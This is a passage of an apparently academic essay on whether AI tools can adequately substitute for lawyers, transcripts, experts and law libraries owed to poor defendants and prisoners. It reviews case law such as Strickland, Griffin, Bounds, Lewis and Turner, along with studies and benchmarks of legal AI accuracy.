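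### Shared errors

Suppose a suppression motion would succeed in each of 10,000 cases. Human lawyers miss the motion in 6 of every 100 cases, at random. The AI misses it in 3 of every 100, but all its misses occur in one kind of case.

In each of those 300 cases, police asked a Spanish speaker in English for permission to search, and he agreed without understanding the question. The police wrote in their report only that he consented, and the AI accepts that statement without further inquiry.

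| Clients | Cases | Motions human lawyers miss | Motions the AI misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers who did not understand the request | 300 | 18 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 9,700 | 582 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 300 |

The AI harms half as many people overall. But a client in the first row has a 6 percent chance of losing his motion with a human lawyer and is certain to lose it with the AI. The AI harms 282 more people in that group and 582 fewer among everyone else.

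Treating the human errors as purely random is a simplification. Lawyers share blind spots too, and before *Padilla* many failed to warn immigrant clients about deportation. But lawyers differ in training and habits, so a client has some chance of getting one who asks the right question, whereas every client of the AI gets the same system.

Judges applying *Strickland* would have trouble finding this pattern. At the low filing rates King found, about ten of the 300 might ever file a claim, probably without a lawyer and before different judges. Each judge would see one missing motion and a police report saying the client consented. The judge would presume that counsel acted reasonably, and could easily imagine a lawyer deciding the motion was weak.

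Each client's most helpful evidence is that the same thing happened to 299 other people, because that would show a defect in the AI rather than a choice. *Strickland* does not stop a judge from considering this evidence, but it does not require anyone to look for it. Cozier (2026), in *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data*, criticises courts for framing these claims around the individual lawyer rather than the capacity of the whole system. That focus would hide even more if a single AI handled thousands of cases.

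The missing motions could also change what judges consider normal practice. When a human lawyer fails to file this motion, the omission stands out because 94 out of 100 colleagues would have filed it. If the AI handles all these cases, local judges will stop seeing the motion, and a later judge might conclude that competent counsel doesn't usually file it. Police could also notice that no one challenges the words "subject consented," which would give them less reason to find an interpreter.

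A successful claim would give one defendant a new trial. Others affected by the same software would each have to bring a separate case and prove prejudice, and many would have missed a deadline or finished their sentences. The ruling would not require the county to fix the software.

The case-by-case method does protect clients in one respect, because the county could not defeat a claim by proving that its AI makes half as many mistakes as human lawyers. Shared errors are also easier to repair once someone finds them. The supplier could correct the AI for every future client, and the county could search its files for the other 299 cases, neither of which is possible with 600 unrelated human mistakes. But *Strickland* leaves that search to the county, which would have to pay to reopen the 299 other bad convictions if it found them.

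### Whether lawyers may have to use AI

As AI improves, defendants may start to complain that their lawyers did not use it. In *Parity in Practice*, an NACDL white paper, Clark (2026) says that defenders have an ethical obligation to use AI and that failing to do so could make their representation incompetent.

Clark bases this partly on the ABA's model rule on competence. Under its commentary, lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. The judges in *Farris* cited the same commentary to warn against using AI carelessly, and six hours of work on the draft did not excuse Howe. A lawyer who accepts both readings has to learn what the tools can do and then check what they produce.

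Clark also argues that prosecutors who can search a seized phone in hours have an advantage over defenders who need weeks. The white paper reports that Kentucky defenders saved hours per case with JusticeText, which makes police recordings searchable, and that a Wisconsin defender used it to uncover police misconduct, including the deliberate destruction of evidence. These are users' accounts, not a comparison of case results, but they make it plausible that a lawyer without such a tool will sometimes miss something important.

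The duty Clark spells out is narrower than the headline claim. Defenders should know what tools exist, how prosecutors use them, when to object, and whether similar tools might help their clients. A lawyer could know all of this and still reasonably decide not to use AI in a particular case, perhaps because he could not keep the client's information confidential.

Judges use professional standards only as guides, so an ethical duty is not a constitutional one. A defendant who argued only that his lawyer should have used AI would almost certainly lose.

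The defendant would do better to focus on what the lawyer missed. Suppose police gave a public defender 60 hours of recordings, and in one of them the main witness says she never saw the attacker's face. The defender had no time to listen to them all. Her office already paid for software that would have found the statement in minutes, but she had never learned to use it. Lack of time is a weak reason for limiting an investigation when a search takes minutes. Her mistake resembles that of Anthony Ray Hinton's lawyer, who did not know he could get money for a better expert. The defendant would also have an unusually good case on prejudice, because he could play the recording to the judge.

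The claim is much weaker if the tool was new, unreliable or forbidden. A lawyer in 2024 did not have to foresee what software would do in 2026. Clark cites a map of 378 orders, local rules and decisions about AI. Some courts prohibit lawyers from using it or require them to disclose that they did.

Many defenders also work for offices that cannot afford the software. Clark acknowledges that the ethical rules may then "demand what defenders cannot deliver". A defender could ask the judge for money, as Hinton's lawyer should have done, and keep a record of any refusal. If the judge refuses, the defender may have done everything a reasonable lawyer could. Her client would then have trouble proving deficient performance, even if the missing recording would have cleared him.

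## Cheaper substitutes the courts have already accepted

Defenders who cannot afford AI software are in a similar position to poor litigants, who have long asked courts for things that richer ones buy. Judges have often let the state supply something cheaper. Their rulings cover trial transcripts, expert witnesses, legal help for prisoners and lawyers at some civil hearings. These rulings are the closest thing American law has to a test for when a cheaper substitute is adequate, but judges apply that test much more strictly in some of these settings than in others.

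### A record of the trial

In *Griffin v. Illinois* (1956), which concerned defendants who could not afford a trial transcript, Justice Black wrote that there can be "no equal justice" when a man's money decides what kind of trial he gets. But he also wrote that Illinois did not have to buy every poor defendant a stenographer's transcript if it could give them an effective appeal another way. In *Draper v. Washington* (1963), the Supreme Court suggested substitutes such as a statement of facts that both sides accept, or a full narrative based on the court reporter's notes. Any substitute had to give the appeals court an equivalent account of the events the defendant was complaining about.

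In *Mayer v. City of Chicago* (1971), a medical student had been fined $500 and given no other punishment. Illinois gave free transcripts only in felony cases, and the Supreme Court rejected that limit. It also held that once a defendant's grounds for appeal plausibly require a full transcript, the state must show that something less would be enough. Eight years later, in *Scott v. Illinois*, the Court held that a defendant who was only fined had no right to an appointed lawyer.

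On the same day as *Mayer*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *Britt v. North Carolina* (1971). Britt's murder trial had ended with a deadlocked jury, and he wanted a free transcript before his retrial a month later. Justice Marshall weighed how valuable the transcript was to Britt and whether something else available to him would do the same job. Britt lost because his lawyer conceded that the court reporter, a friend of all the local lawyers in their small town, would have read him the notes of the first trial whenever he asked.

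Without that concession, Britt might well have won. The state courts had said that he and his lawyer could rely on their memories or have the reporter read out old testimony during the retrial, but Marshall doubted that either was good enough. He also wrote that a defendant need not disprove alternatives "suggested by the State or conjured up by a court in hindsight". Lower courts have varied. In *United States v. Jonas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that a defendant need not point to inconsistent testimony to get a transcript. But the Tenth Circuit's *Turner v. Malley* (1979) describes a state court that cited *Britt* and accepted something close to what Marshall had doubted, a reporter who would read out earlier testimony if a conflict arose.

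A county could now save money with transcripts made by speech-recognition software. Under *Draper* and *Mayer*, a good average accuracy rate would not be enough if the software had turned "I didn't see him" into "I did see him" in the testimony at issue. An AI summary of the trial would be harder to defend because it would leave out witnesses' exact words. Justice Douglas, dissenting in *Britt*, pointed out that those words may suggest a defence the lawyer could not have predicted.

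### An expert, but not a choice of experts

Oklahoma charged Glen Ake with murdering a couple and wounding their two children. His only defence was insanity, but the trial judge refused to provide a psychiatrist, and no expert testified about his state of mind at the time of the crime. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court held that if a defendant first shows that his sanity is likely to be a significant issue, the state must give him access to a competent psychiatrist who will examine him and help prepare and present his defence. The state does not have to let him choose the psychiatrist or give him money to hire his own, whereas a richer defendant could consult several and call the most helpful one to testify.

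James McWilliams faced a death sentence in Alabama. Two days before his sentencing hearing, his lawyer received a report from a neuropsychologist who worked for the state. The lawyer said he needed an expert to interpret the report and newly arrived medical records, but the judge refused to give him more time. In *McWilliams v. Dunn* (2017), five justices held that Alabama had not met its duty under *Ake*, because no expert had helped the defence evaluate the findings, prepare arguments or present them. They did not decide whether the expert must work only for the defence.

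An AI-generated analysis of a client's medical records would fail for the same reason if the defence lawyer had nobody to explain it. Software that could answer her questions and help her plan a cross-examination would do more of what *Ake* requires. But *Ake* entitles the defendant to a psychiatrist who examines him, and software can't testify.

### Books instead of lawyers

In the 1970s North Carolina held about 13,000 prisoners in 77 prison units and had one prison law library, which a federal judge called "severely inadequate". He told the state to devise a plan and suggested that lawyers, law students or public defenders might work at least as well as books. The state chose books and proposed seven main libraries, where it would take prisoners for a day of research. It estimated that about 350 people a week could use the system. At that rate each prisoner could have had one day about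 every 37 weeks, though many would not have wanted one.

The U.S. Supreme Court approved North Carolina's plan for prison law libraries in *Bounds v. Smith* (1977), with three justices dissenting. Prisons had to provide "adequate law libraries or adequate assistance from persons trained in the law", and the state could choose which. Justice Marshall wrote that cost may influence how a state provides access to the courts but cannot justify denying that right altogether. He thought legal assistance might have advantages over libraries alone, and cited an estimate that as few as 500 full-time lawyers could serve every prisoner in the country.

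North Carolina had argued that libraries would be useless because prisoners were "ill-equipped to use" lawbooks. Yet when it sought 90 percent of the cost from a federal agency, it said the libraries would give prisoners effective access to the courts. Marshall noted the inconsistency and replied that prisoners had used lawbooks to bring serious claims to the Supreme Court. Those claims show that some prisoners could use lawbooks, but the justices would never have seen the petitions that others failed to write.

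Nineteen years later, in *Lewis v. Casey* (1996), the Supreme Court cut the right back. A federal judge had ordered Arizona to improve its prison libraries. His order set the libraries' opening hours, the librarians' qualifications and even permissible noise levels, according to an article also titled *Lewis v. Casey* from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Scalia wrote that prisoners have no free-standing right to a library or to legal help, and must prove actual injury. *Right to learn law and go to court* (2025), a Columbia Law School manual for prisoners, explains that they must show that the lack of resources made them lose the chance to raise a specific legal claim, for example by preventing an appeal. The claim must be at least arguable and must challenge a sentence or prison conditions.

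Scalia also suggested that a state might replace libraries with a little legal advice and court forms that ask only for facts. Arizona soon did something similar. According to Prison Legal News' *Experiment in Access*, the state announced that it would close all but one of its 34 prison law libraries in August 1997. It replaced them with nine paralegals for 23,000 prisoners. The paralegals could help only with the forms that start a case. They could refuse to help with claims they thought frivolous, and prisoners could not appeal the refusal. To get help, a prisoner had to give a list of his claims to prison staff, who might be the people he wanted to sue.

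### A form instead of a lawyer

In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted paperwork in place of a lawyer for people facing up to a year in jail. A South Carolina family court had ordered Michael Turner to pay $51.73 a week in child support, and by January 2008 he owed $5,728.76. Neither he nor the child's mother had a lawyer at the brief hearing. Turner told the judge that he had been on drugs, had broken his back and had applied for disability benefits. The judge asked no follow-up questions and sentenced him to 12 months unless he paid everything. The judge also left blank the line on the printed order for whether Turner was able to pay.

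That line mattered because this was civil contempt, which courts use to make people obey an order. They may not use it to jail someone who clearly cannot obey. The Sixth Amendment covers only criminal cases, so Justice Breyer, writing for five justices, applied the *Mathews* factors. He agreed that the threat of jail argued strongly for a lawyer. On the other side, he thought that ability to pay is often a simple question, and that giving one parent a lawyer when the other had none could delay payments and make the hearing less fair. He also thought four cheaper safeguards would greatly reduce the risk of mistakes:

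1. notice that ability to pay is a critical issue;
2. a form, or something equivalent, that asks about the parent's finances;
3. a chance to respond to questions and statements about them at the hearing;
4. an express finding by the judge that the parent can pay.

Turner had received no clear notice, no form and no finding, so jailing him was unlawful even though he had no automatic right to a lawyer. The federal government had proposed these safeguards in a brief, and Justice Thomas objected in dissent that neither side had raised them.

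Breyer left open unusually complex cases and hearings where the parent owes the money to the state, which will probably have a lawyer. The second category is large, since figures in the opinion indicate that nearly half of unpaid child support nationwide was owed to the government.

### When a substitute is enough

In each of these lines of cases, judges ask whether the cheaper substitute does what the litigant needs, and they never require the best version available. The cases differ on who must prove that the substitute works.

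| What a richer litigant could buy | What courts have accepted | Usual opponent | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | An equivalent record | Prosecutor | The state must show that the substitute is enough, once the need is plausible |
| Chosen psychiatrist | One competent psychiatrist who helps the defence | Prosecutor, often with experts | The defendant must first show that sanity will matter |
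| Lawyer for a prisoner's own case | A library, paralegals or forms | Lawyers for the state | The prisoner must show that he lost an arguable claim |
| Lawyer at a child support contempt hearing | Notice, a form, a chance to respond and a finding | The other parent, without a lawyer | A parent need not show that a lawyer would have won the case |

The burden of proof explains these differences better than what the litigant might lose or whether the opponent has a lawyer. A medical student with $500 in fines got a demanding test for any substitute for his transcript, while a prisoner challenging a life sentence gets the weakest protection in the table. The opponent's representation explains some of the difference, since Breyer relied on the other parent's lack of a lawyer, but prisoners usually face state lawyers and still do badly. Substitutes for transcripts are also easier to judge, because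 a court can compare them with what people said at trial, while nobody can easily tell what a prisoner would have filed with better help.

### A chatbot provided by the court

Suppose a family court sends every parent who is behind on child support a link to an AI chatbot. The chatbot explains that the judge must decide whether the parent can pay, asks about income, rent and health, and fills in the financial form. If Turner had typed that he had broken his back, the chatbot could have asked when he expected to work again and whether he had medical records. It would provide Breyer's first two safeguards, probably better than a printed form, and help the parent prepare for the third, but only the judge can provide the fourth. The mother could use the chatbot too, so it would not create the imbalance Breyer feared from giving one side a lawyer.

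This may be the easiest legal use of AI to defend under existing rulings, because the chatbot replaces a form rather than a person. But the software can hide an omission that a blank box on a paper form would reveal. If it leaves out Turner's disability application, the judge sees a form that looks complete and may conclude that he can pay.

*Turner* gives less support for a chatbot when the state is collecting its own money. It gives no support for the AI defender in the imagined county, because the defender's clients face criminal charges and have a right to counsel no matter how good the forms are.

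### AI on a prison tablet

Prisons already rely heavily on legal software. The research organisation Ithaka S+R reviewed state prison policies between August 2024 and January 2025 and found that nearly every state had a contract with LexisNexis or Westlaw, which sell legal databases. Many prisoners can use these databases on tablets, which give them more time with up-to-date law than a shelf of books did. But prisoners seldom get training, and one lawyer told the researchers that learning to use such databases had taken a semester of law school. In Texas, correctional staff run the law library. Utah's policy is that prisons with an electronic library should generally use it instead of a contract lawyer.

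The researchers acknowledge that written policies can differ from practice, but at least one prisoner's account is consistent with their findings. Isabell-Taylor, in *Are Prison Law Libraries Set Up to Fail?*, writes from Michigan that prisoners there get at most four hours a week in the library and no class on LexisNexis, and that a high-school diploma or its equivalent disqualifies them from a legal writer's help.

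Some prisoners have found AI legal help on their own. Filter's *AI Chatbots Bring Unexpected Business Boom to Jailhouse Lawyers* (2026) reports the accounts of a few people from one Tennessee prison without internet access, where prisoners use chatbots on smuggled phones or ask relatives to use them. They take the results to jailhouse lawyers, fellow prisoners who have taught themselves law. One jailhouse lawyer had eight such requests in a week. In one case an AI program found that a sentence had been miscalculated, and the jailhouse lawyer who checked it agreed. Interviewees said that no court had yet rejected their AI-inspired motions, but it was too early to say whether any would succeed.

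Official tablets are also spreading. *DOJ announces 'inmate tablets' despite CA pornography scandal* (Rowe, 2026) reported in July that the Justice Department had announced tablets that would expand programming and replace many paper systems. A prison that already supplies tablets could add an AI legal assistant fairly easily.

It probably would not matter that such an assistant is neither a library nor a person trained in the law. *Bounds* allowed other methods, and *Lewis* requires no particular method, only "the capability of bringing contemplated challenges". Alexi's *Is a prisoner entitled to access to a law library* reprints the passage. A good assistant could give that capability to people whom databases never helped. Someone who cannot read could talk to it, and a Spanish speaker could ask questions in Spanish.

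If a prison's AI legal assistant made a mistake, the prisoner would have to prove actual injury. A state prisoner normally has one year to file a federal habeas case. Suppose the assistant tells him he has two, he files after 18 months, and the judge dismisses the case. The saved conversation would show why he was late, which is better evidence than most prisoners have when a book is missing from the law library. He would still need to show that his claim was arguable and persuade the judge to hold the prison responsible.

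A prison could also limit what the assistant does. Ithaka S+R found that many states forbid prisoners who work as library clerks from helping other prisoners with grievances or civil rights complaints against the prison system. A state might want the same rule for its assistant. *Lewis* protects claims about prison conditions, so a prisoner with no other help who lost such a claim because the assistant refused to discuss it would have a fairly strong case.

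A state-provided AI assistant might leave prisoners with less human help. In *Johnson v. Avery* (1969), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on jailhouse lawyers because the prisoners had no other legal assistance. A state with AI on every tablet could argue that its prisoners now have that assistance, and reinstate the ban. In Tennessee, a ban would stop jailhouse lawyers from checking whether the cases an AI cites are real.

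### Whether *Bounds* is a warning

Abel (2013), in *Ineffective Assistance of Library*, argues that the prison law library was never a practical way to reach the courts. He says that it began in the early twentieth century as a way to control prisoners' behaviour, and that judges only later linked it to access to the courts. He adds that it made little sense to expect untrained prisoners, many of whom could not read or did not speak English, to manage with a few books.

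The most important difference here between AI and a book is that AI can explain the law to someone without training. *Bounds* also left states free to provide more than books. Connecticut hires law firms to advise prisoners and help them prepare documents. In Minnesota, three librarians work only with prisoners and take their calls. In the year to July 2024, they served 2,439 people, nearly 30 percent of the state's prison population.

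The way courts supervised prison law libraries is a warning for AI. The justices approved North Carolina's libraries before anyone had shown that most prisoners could use them, and after *Lewis* only a prisoner who could prove a lost claim could complain. Under the same rules, a state could buy a poor AI assistant and keep it for decades without testing whether it helped anyone file a better petition. The transcript cases are a better model because *Mayer* requires the state to show that its substitute works. Under that rule, North Carolina would have had to prove in *Bounds* that prisoners could use its libraries, although it argued in that case that they could not.

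## How well AI does legal work for people who cannot pay

Under *Mayer*, a state that offers a substitute for a transcript must prove that the substitute works. If judges applied the same rule to a county's AI defender, the county would need to measure the AI's work and compare it with the help defendants get now. Someone accused of shoplifting who faces only a fine may have no lawyer. A defendant who faces jail may get a lawyer who has only a few hours for the case, or a team with its own investigators. AI is probably better than no help, and it may match a rushed lawyer on legal research. Nobody has shown that it can replace such a team, and a study of murder cases in Philadelphia suggests that a good defence team gets much better results than an ordinary appointed lawyer.

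### How much the human lawyer matters

Lawyers' results are hard to compare because some lawyers get easier cases. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) avoids this problem by using a Philadelphia assignment rule. From April 1993, the city's courts assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not pay to the Defender Association, a nonprofit public defender. Judges appointed private lawyers for the others, and the county paid those lawyers. The study covers 3,157 defendants in cases from 1994 to 2005.

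Having the Association as counsel cut a defendant's chance of a murder conviction by 19 percent, his chance of a life sentence by 62 percent, and his expected time in prison by 24 percent.

Many defendants changed lawyers. Only 59 percent of those assigned to the Association still had it at arraignment, while 16 percent of those assigned to private lawyers had moved to it. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the two groups as the courts had first assigned them. Of those assigned to private lawyers, 26.2 percent received life sentences, compared with 19.5 percent of those assigned to the Association. The assignment changed who the lawyer was for only about 44 percent of defendants, so dividing the 6.7-point gap by 0.44 gives the effect on those defendants, a reduction of about 15 percentage points. After adjustments for age, charges and criminal record, the reduction is 16 points, or 62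 percent of the 26.2 percent rate.

The finding on life sentences is solid, but the one on murder convictions is weaker. It is statistically significant only after those adjustments, and it loses significance when corrected for the number of outcomes tested. About 80 percent of each group were convicted of something. The Association's clients also pleaded guilty more often, so part of its advantage may have come from negotiating. Anderson had once worked for the Association, but a clerk's log book determined who got which lawyer, which leaves little room for bias.

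Every defendant in the study had a licensed lawyer. The Association assigned two lawyers to each case, along with investigators and specialists who gathered evidence about the client's life for sentencing. It could hire experts from its own budget, while appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for the money. Judges and lawyers told the researchers that the appointment system made thorough preparation less likely. If a county found that its AI was as good as the average appointed lawyer in Philadelphia, the AI would have matched the service whose clients received far more life sentences.

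### People who use AI and have no lawyer

Most evidence about people without lawyers concerns civil plaintiffs, who chose to sue. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a 2018 study which found that plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 percent of their federal cases between 1998 and 2017. Many of them presumably had weak claims that no lawyer could have fixed.

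Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, looked for the effects of AI in more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which someone had no lawyer stayed near 11 percent for about two decades, then rose to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. Plaintiffs made up almost all of the increase. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year. It flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022, and 18 percent of those from early 2026. People without lawyers won outright in under 1 percent of resolved cases both before and after AI tools became common.

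The study doesn't show that people without lawyers are filing AI-written complaints and gaining nothing from them. The detector's sample mixes lawyers' complaints with everyone else's and contains too few from people without lawyers to support that conclusion. Nobody matched the complaints flagged as AI-written to the outcomes of their cases. The outcome figures cover only cases that ended within 180 days, and the researchers make no claim about cause because everyone got access to the same AI models at once.

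The win rate could also have stayed flat because AI brought weaker claims into court but helped people present them better. A steady win rate across more cases also means that more people get something, and settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. For plaintiffs who would otherwise never have sued, the right comparison is with not suing.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared the writing in 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers with the outcomes of their cases. The data did not show who had used AI, so the study flagged complaints with unusually even sentences, varied vocabulary and words that AI favours. Among complaints filed since ChatGPT's release and written without a court form, the flagged ones cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4 for the rest, but judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared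 with 53.6 percent of the others.

A complaint can evidently look more professional without being stronger. AI did not necessarily make any particular complaint worse, since people with poor claims may be more likely to rely on it. The study provides even less evidence about winning, because only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment for one side, and the reported win rate of 6.4 percent amounts to three wins.

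These plaintiffs are not all poor. As total filings grew by more than half, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers who had their court fees waived fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, though on those figures the number with waivers still rose by about 30 percent. Neither study includes criminal defendants, who do not choose to be in court.

### What public defenders have found

For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence about where AI might help. Sixteen were eager to use it to make sense of evidence, mainly to transcribe and summarise recordings. One said he reads much faster than he can listen. Another had a case with over a hundred thousand records, many of them duplicates. A third described twelve hours of video, perhaps ten of which had nothing to do with the crime.

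They were more doubtful about the rest of the job. Nine said the AI output they had seen was unhelpful or unreliable. One research attorney asked about the standard for declaring a mistrial and got a case that only mentioned an earlier mistrial. Another lawyer found that AI tools from the big legal databases cited real cases for points those cases did not support, an error that is harder to spot than an invented case. Most participants thought AI had little to offer in court or in planning a defence.

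The interviews help identify what defenders need, but they don't measure AI's accuracy. Fifty-nine percent of participants had never used AI professionally. Busy defenders were also hard to recruit, so the few who agreed may not be typical. Those who tried an early chatbot may be judging outdated software.

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by New Jersey's public defender. Experienced defenders gave NotebookLM, a Google program that answers from documents the user supplies, a small set of relevant briefs and asked it 100 questions. They found problems in 66 percent of the answers. The problems included invented citations and missed legal nuances, but also answers that were too long, so the 66 percent is not an error rate.

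The office chose to build a search tool rather than have AI write answers. The tool searches 2,896 of the office's past appeal briefs, along with guidance documents, and shows defenders the passages most relevant to their question. AI writes only a short summary of each result. In trials, defenders marked 66 percent of the passages they reviewed as relevant.

Even search was difficult. The researchers made a public version of the test with 170 real defenders' questions and tried eight existing search models on it. On average, the best one put only 37 percent of the relevant passages among its top five results. Training the models on standard legal datasets made them worse at defenders' questions, which is a reason to distrust a supplier whose evidence comes from bar examinations. A defender can cope with incomplete results by searching again or asking a colleague, but a client whose only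 adviser is the software would not know that anything was missing.

### Tests of legal research and drafting

The best known figures on legal AI describe older products. Magesh and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Cheong and colleagues, found that AI research tools from Lexis and Westlaw gave incorrect information 17 to 34 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4. Some of these errors were hallucinations, false content that an AI system presents as real. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the figures should not be used to describe current models.

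*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. Practising lawyers wrote 413 research questions, 117 of them involving criminal law, and a checklist for each answer. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions, and had up to three hours per question. An answer passed only if it met every item on its checklist (about nine on average) and its citations passed a check.

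The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9 percent of the questions, at about $3 per question. It earned 85.4 percent of the available points, so most of its failed answers were largely right. But across all the models, answers to 29.5 percent of questions lacked at least one of the most heavily weighted points, such as the main legal conclusion.

The value of an incomplete answer depends on whether AI assists a lawyer or replaces one. Suppose the AI correctly explains when police may search a car but misses a recent state ruling that makes the search in this case illegal. A defense lawyer who knows the area or checks the answer may find the ruling and still save an afternoon of work, while a client advised only by the AI may plead guilty without knowing that the search was illegal.

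The models did much worse without search tools. Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 8.7 percent of questions when answering from memory, so a county that bought a strong model but skimped on its legal database would get poor service. Results also varied by subject, from an average of 44.2 percent in health law to 14.9 percent in family law, where many poor people have no lawyer. Every model did worse on questions that involved conflicting authorities.

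Drozdov and colleagues compared the models with an expert answer key, and each question took about four hours of lawyers' time to prepare, so these scores do not show that AI is worse than a lawyer. A defender who has five hours for an entire misdemeanour case might give fewer passing answers than the AI did. Lawyers who marked the same answers agreed only about 88 percent of the time on whether an answer passed. Models released since then would probably score higher.

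A harder test comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks in which an AI reads a client's file and produces finished work for review. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reported in May that leading models had fully completed fewer than 10 percent of them. The tasks imitate work at large law firms, so the results are weak evidence of how AI would handle a bail application. Vals AI has since run its own version and warns that its scores can't be compared with those from other versions.

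There is less evidence about people working with AI. According to Stammbach and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Schwarcz and Choi found that AI helps law students draft documents faster. Faster drafting would matter to an overloaded defender, but it would help her clients only if she spent the saved hours on their cases. Anderson and Heaton compared clients with different lawyers, but none of the studies described here compared clients whose lawyers had AI with clients whose lawyers did not.

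### Right on average, wrong for some clients

An adequacy standard requires that every client get at least the minimum, so a high average is not enough. Suppose a county scores defence work out of 100 and treats 60 as the minimum. One AI system scores 90 in 940 of 1,000 cases but 30 in the other 60, where key documents are handwritten. A second system scores 75 in every case. The first system averages 86, but it leaves 60 people without an adequate defence. The county should buy the second system, or buy the first and give the cases with handwritten documents to a lawyer.

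The county should therefore judge a system by the worst results that recur in everyday cases. In a criminal court, those cases include handwritten documents and frightened clients. The system's best results don't help clients who get worse ones. Judging it by the worst result imaginable would be unfair, because no human lawyer could meet that standard either.

Most published scores don't show this problem because they report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8 percent, and the best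 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent.

The number falls because each additional answer is another chance to be wrong. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are random, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row is 0.97 to the 16th power, or about 61 percent. The models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated in certain questions. Errors of this kind leave most clients unaffected but harm the same group every time, as when the imagined AI never filed suppression motions for Spanish speakers.

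Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right on only some tries. A county could catch many of the inconsistent errors by running the AI several times and sending disagreements to a lawyer, but this would not reveal the consistent errors, because the AI would give the same wrong answer each time.

In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle and overlooked the detail that had changed. This kind of error is especially worrying for criminal defence. A shoplifting case can look like many others except for one fact, such as a receipt in the client's coat pocket. Software that handled it like the others would fail the client who most needed individual attention.

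The percentages do not predict how often an AI defender would fail, because the questions were not about law and the researchers chose ones that at least one model had already failed. Misreading images caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and the leading models were more consistent on text. The weakness with images still matters because many defenders most want AI to review video.

People make mistakes on easy questions too. The volunteers who tried one question from each group got about 91 percent right, and Kelly and colleagues did not retest them for consistency. Human lawyers' performance also varies, as it did in Philadelphia. A county that tested its AI for consistency but not its lawyers would hold the AI to a stricter standard.

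### The work that researchers have not tested

The tests cover only part of a defender's job, mostly the part that consists of text.

| Defence work | What researchers have measured | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Whether answers are complete and properly cited | How an overloaded defender would do on the same questions |
| Drafting | Students' speed; dismissals of AI-like complaints | Whether AI-drafted defence motions succeed |
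| Reviewing evidence | Defenders' own accounts of time saved | How often AI misses something that matters |
| Interviewing and advising | Performance with simulated clients | Whether real clients confide in it and understand its advice |
| Investigating, negotiating, questioning witnesses | No results in these studies | How AI compares with any lawyer |

Simulated clients can partly test how well AI advises people. *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports results from J1-EVAL, a test in which AI must draw out the facts of a case over several exchanges. One small model scored 44.5 on answering legal questions but only 26.2 on consultation. Larger models may do better, but real clients may withhold facts that a simulated client would share, because they are ashamed or suspect that the county's software reports to the prosecutor.

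A defendant's trust in their lawyer can affect their sentence. One defender told Cheong and colleagues about a client whose father had beaten the client's mother and been violent to the children. The judge could take that history into account, which could lower the sentencing range from 5–10 years to 3–5. The defender thought people would not tell a computer such things. Some might find it easier than telling a stranger, but none of these studies tested that.

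Software can suggest whom to interview, but a person has to visit the witness, who may not talk until the third visit. In Philadelphia, the team with investigators and specialists in clients' backgrounds got much better results than appointed lawyers, who also knew the law. An AI that scores perfectly on legal research but has no investigator might do no better than those lawyers.

Negotiating a plea deal depends partly on local knowledge. One defender said that people charged with misdemeanours in Washington, D.C., often have little reason to accept a deal, because the immediate penalties are minor and the conviction stays on their record. Another warned that judges and prosecutors do not always behave as published opinions suggest, so an AI trained mainly on those opinions could misjudge an offer. A county could give the AI records of past plea deals, which might make it better informed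 than a new defender, but that too would need testing.

One defender thought AI could help plan a cross-examination. Responding to a witness's unexpected answer is harder, because the lawyer has only seconds to decide whether to press the point or sit down. Another defender noted that she can't stop in the middle of an argument to check whether the software is right.

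## AI in medical care the state must provide

A convicted defendant can win a new trial because his lawyer made a serious mistake, even if nobody noticed it at the time. But a prisoner who sues over bad medical care under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, must show that an official knew he was in danger and failed to respond reasonably. AI could make that knowledge harder to prove, because software can detect a danger without any official learning of it. Outside prison, many poor people rely on Medicaid. Its legal requirements are broader, but patients often can't enforce them in court.

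### Seventeen appointments and no X-ray

In November 1973 a bale of cotton fell on a Texas prisoner named Gamble while he was unloading a truck. Over the next three months medical staff saw him 17 times. They diagnosed a strained back and prescribed rest, muscle relaxants and painkillers, but never X-rayed his back. He said staff had also lost one of his prescriptions for four days, ignored a doctor's order to move him to a lower bunk, and put him in solitary confinement for refusing to work.

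In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the Supreme Court held that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs violates the Eighth Amendment. But it called the decision whether to order an X-ray "a classic example of a matter for medical judgment" and said that getting it wrong was at most malpractice. A prisoner can sue for malpractice in state court, where he has to prove negligence but the doctor's state of mind usually doesn't matter.

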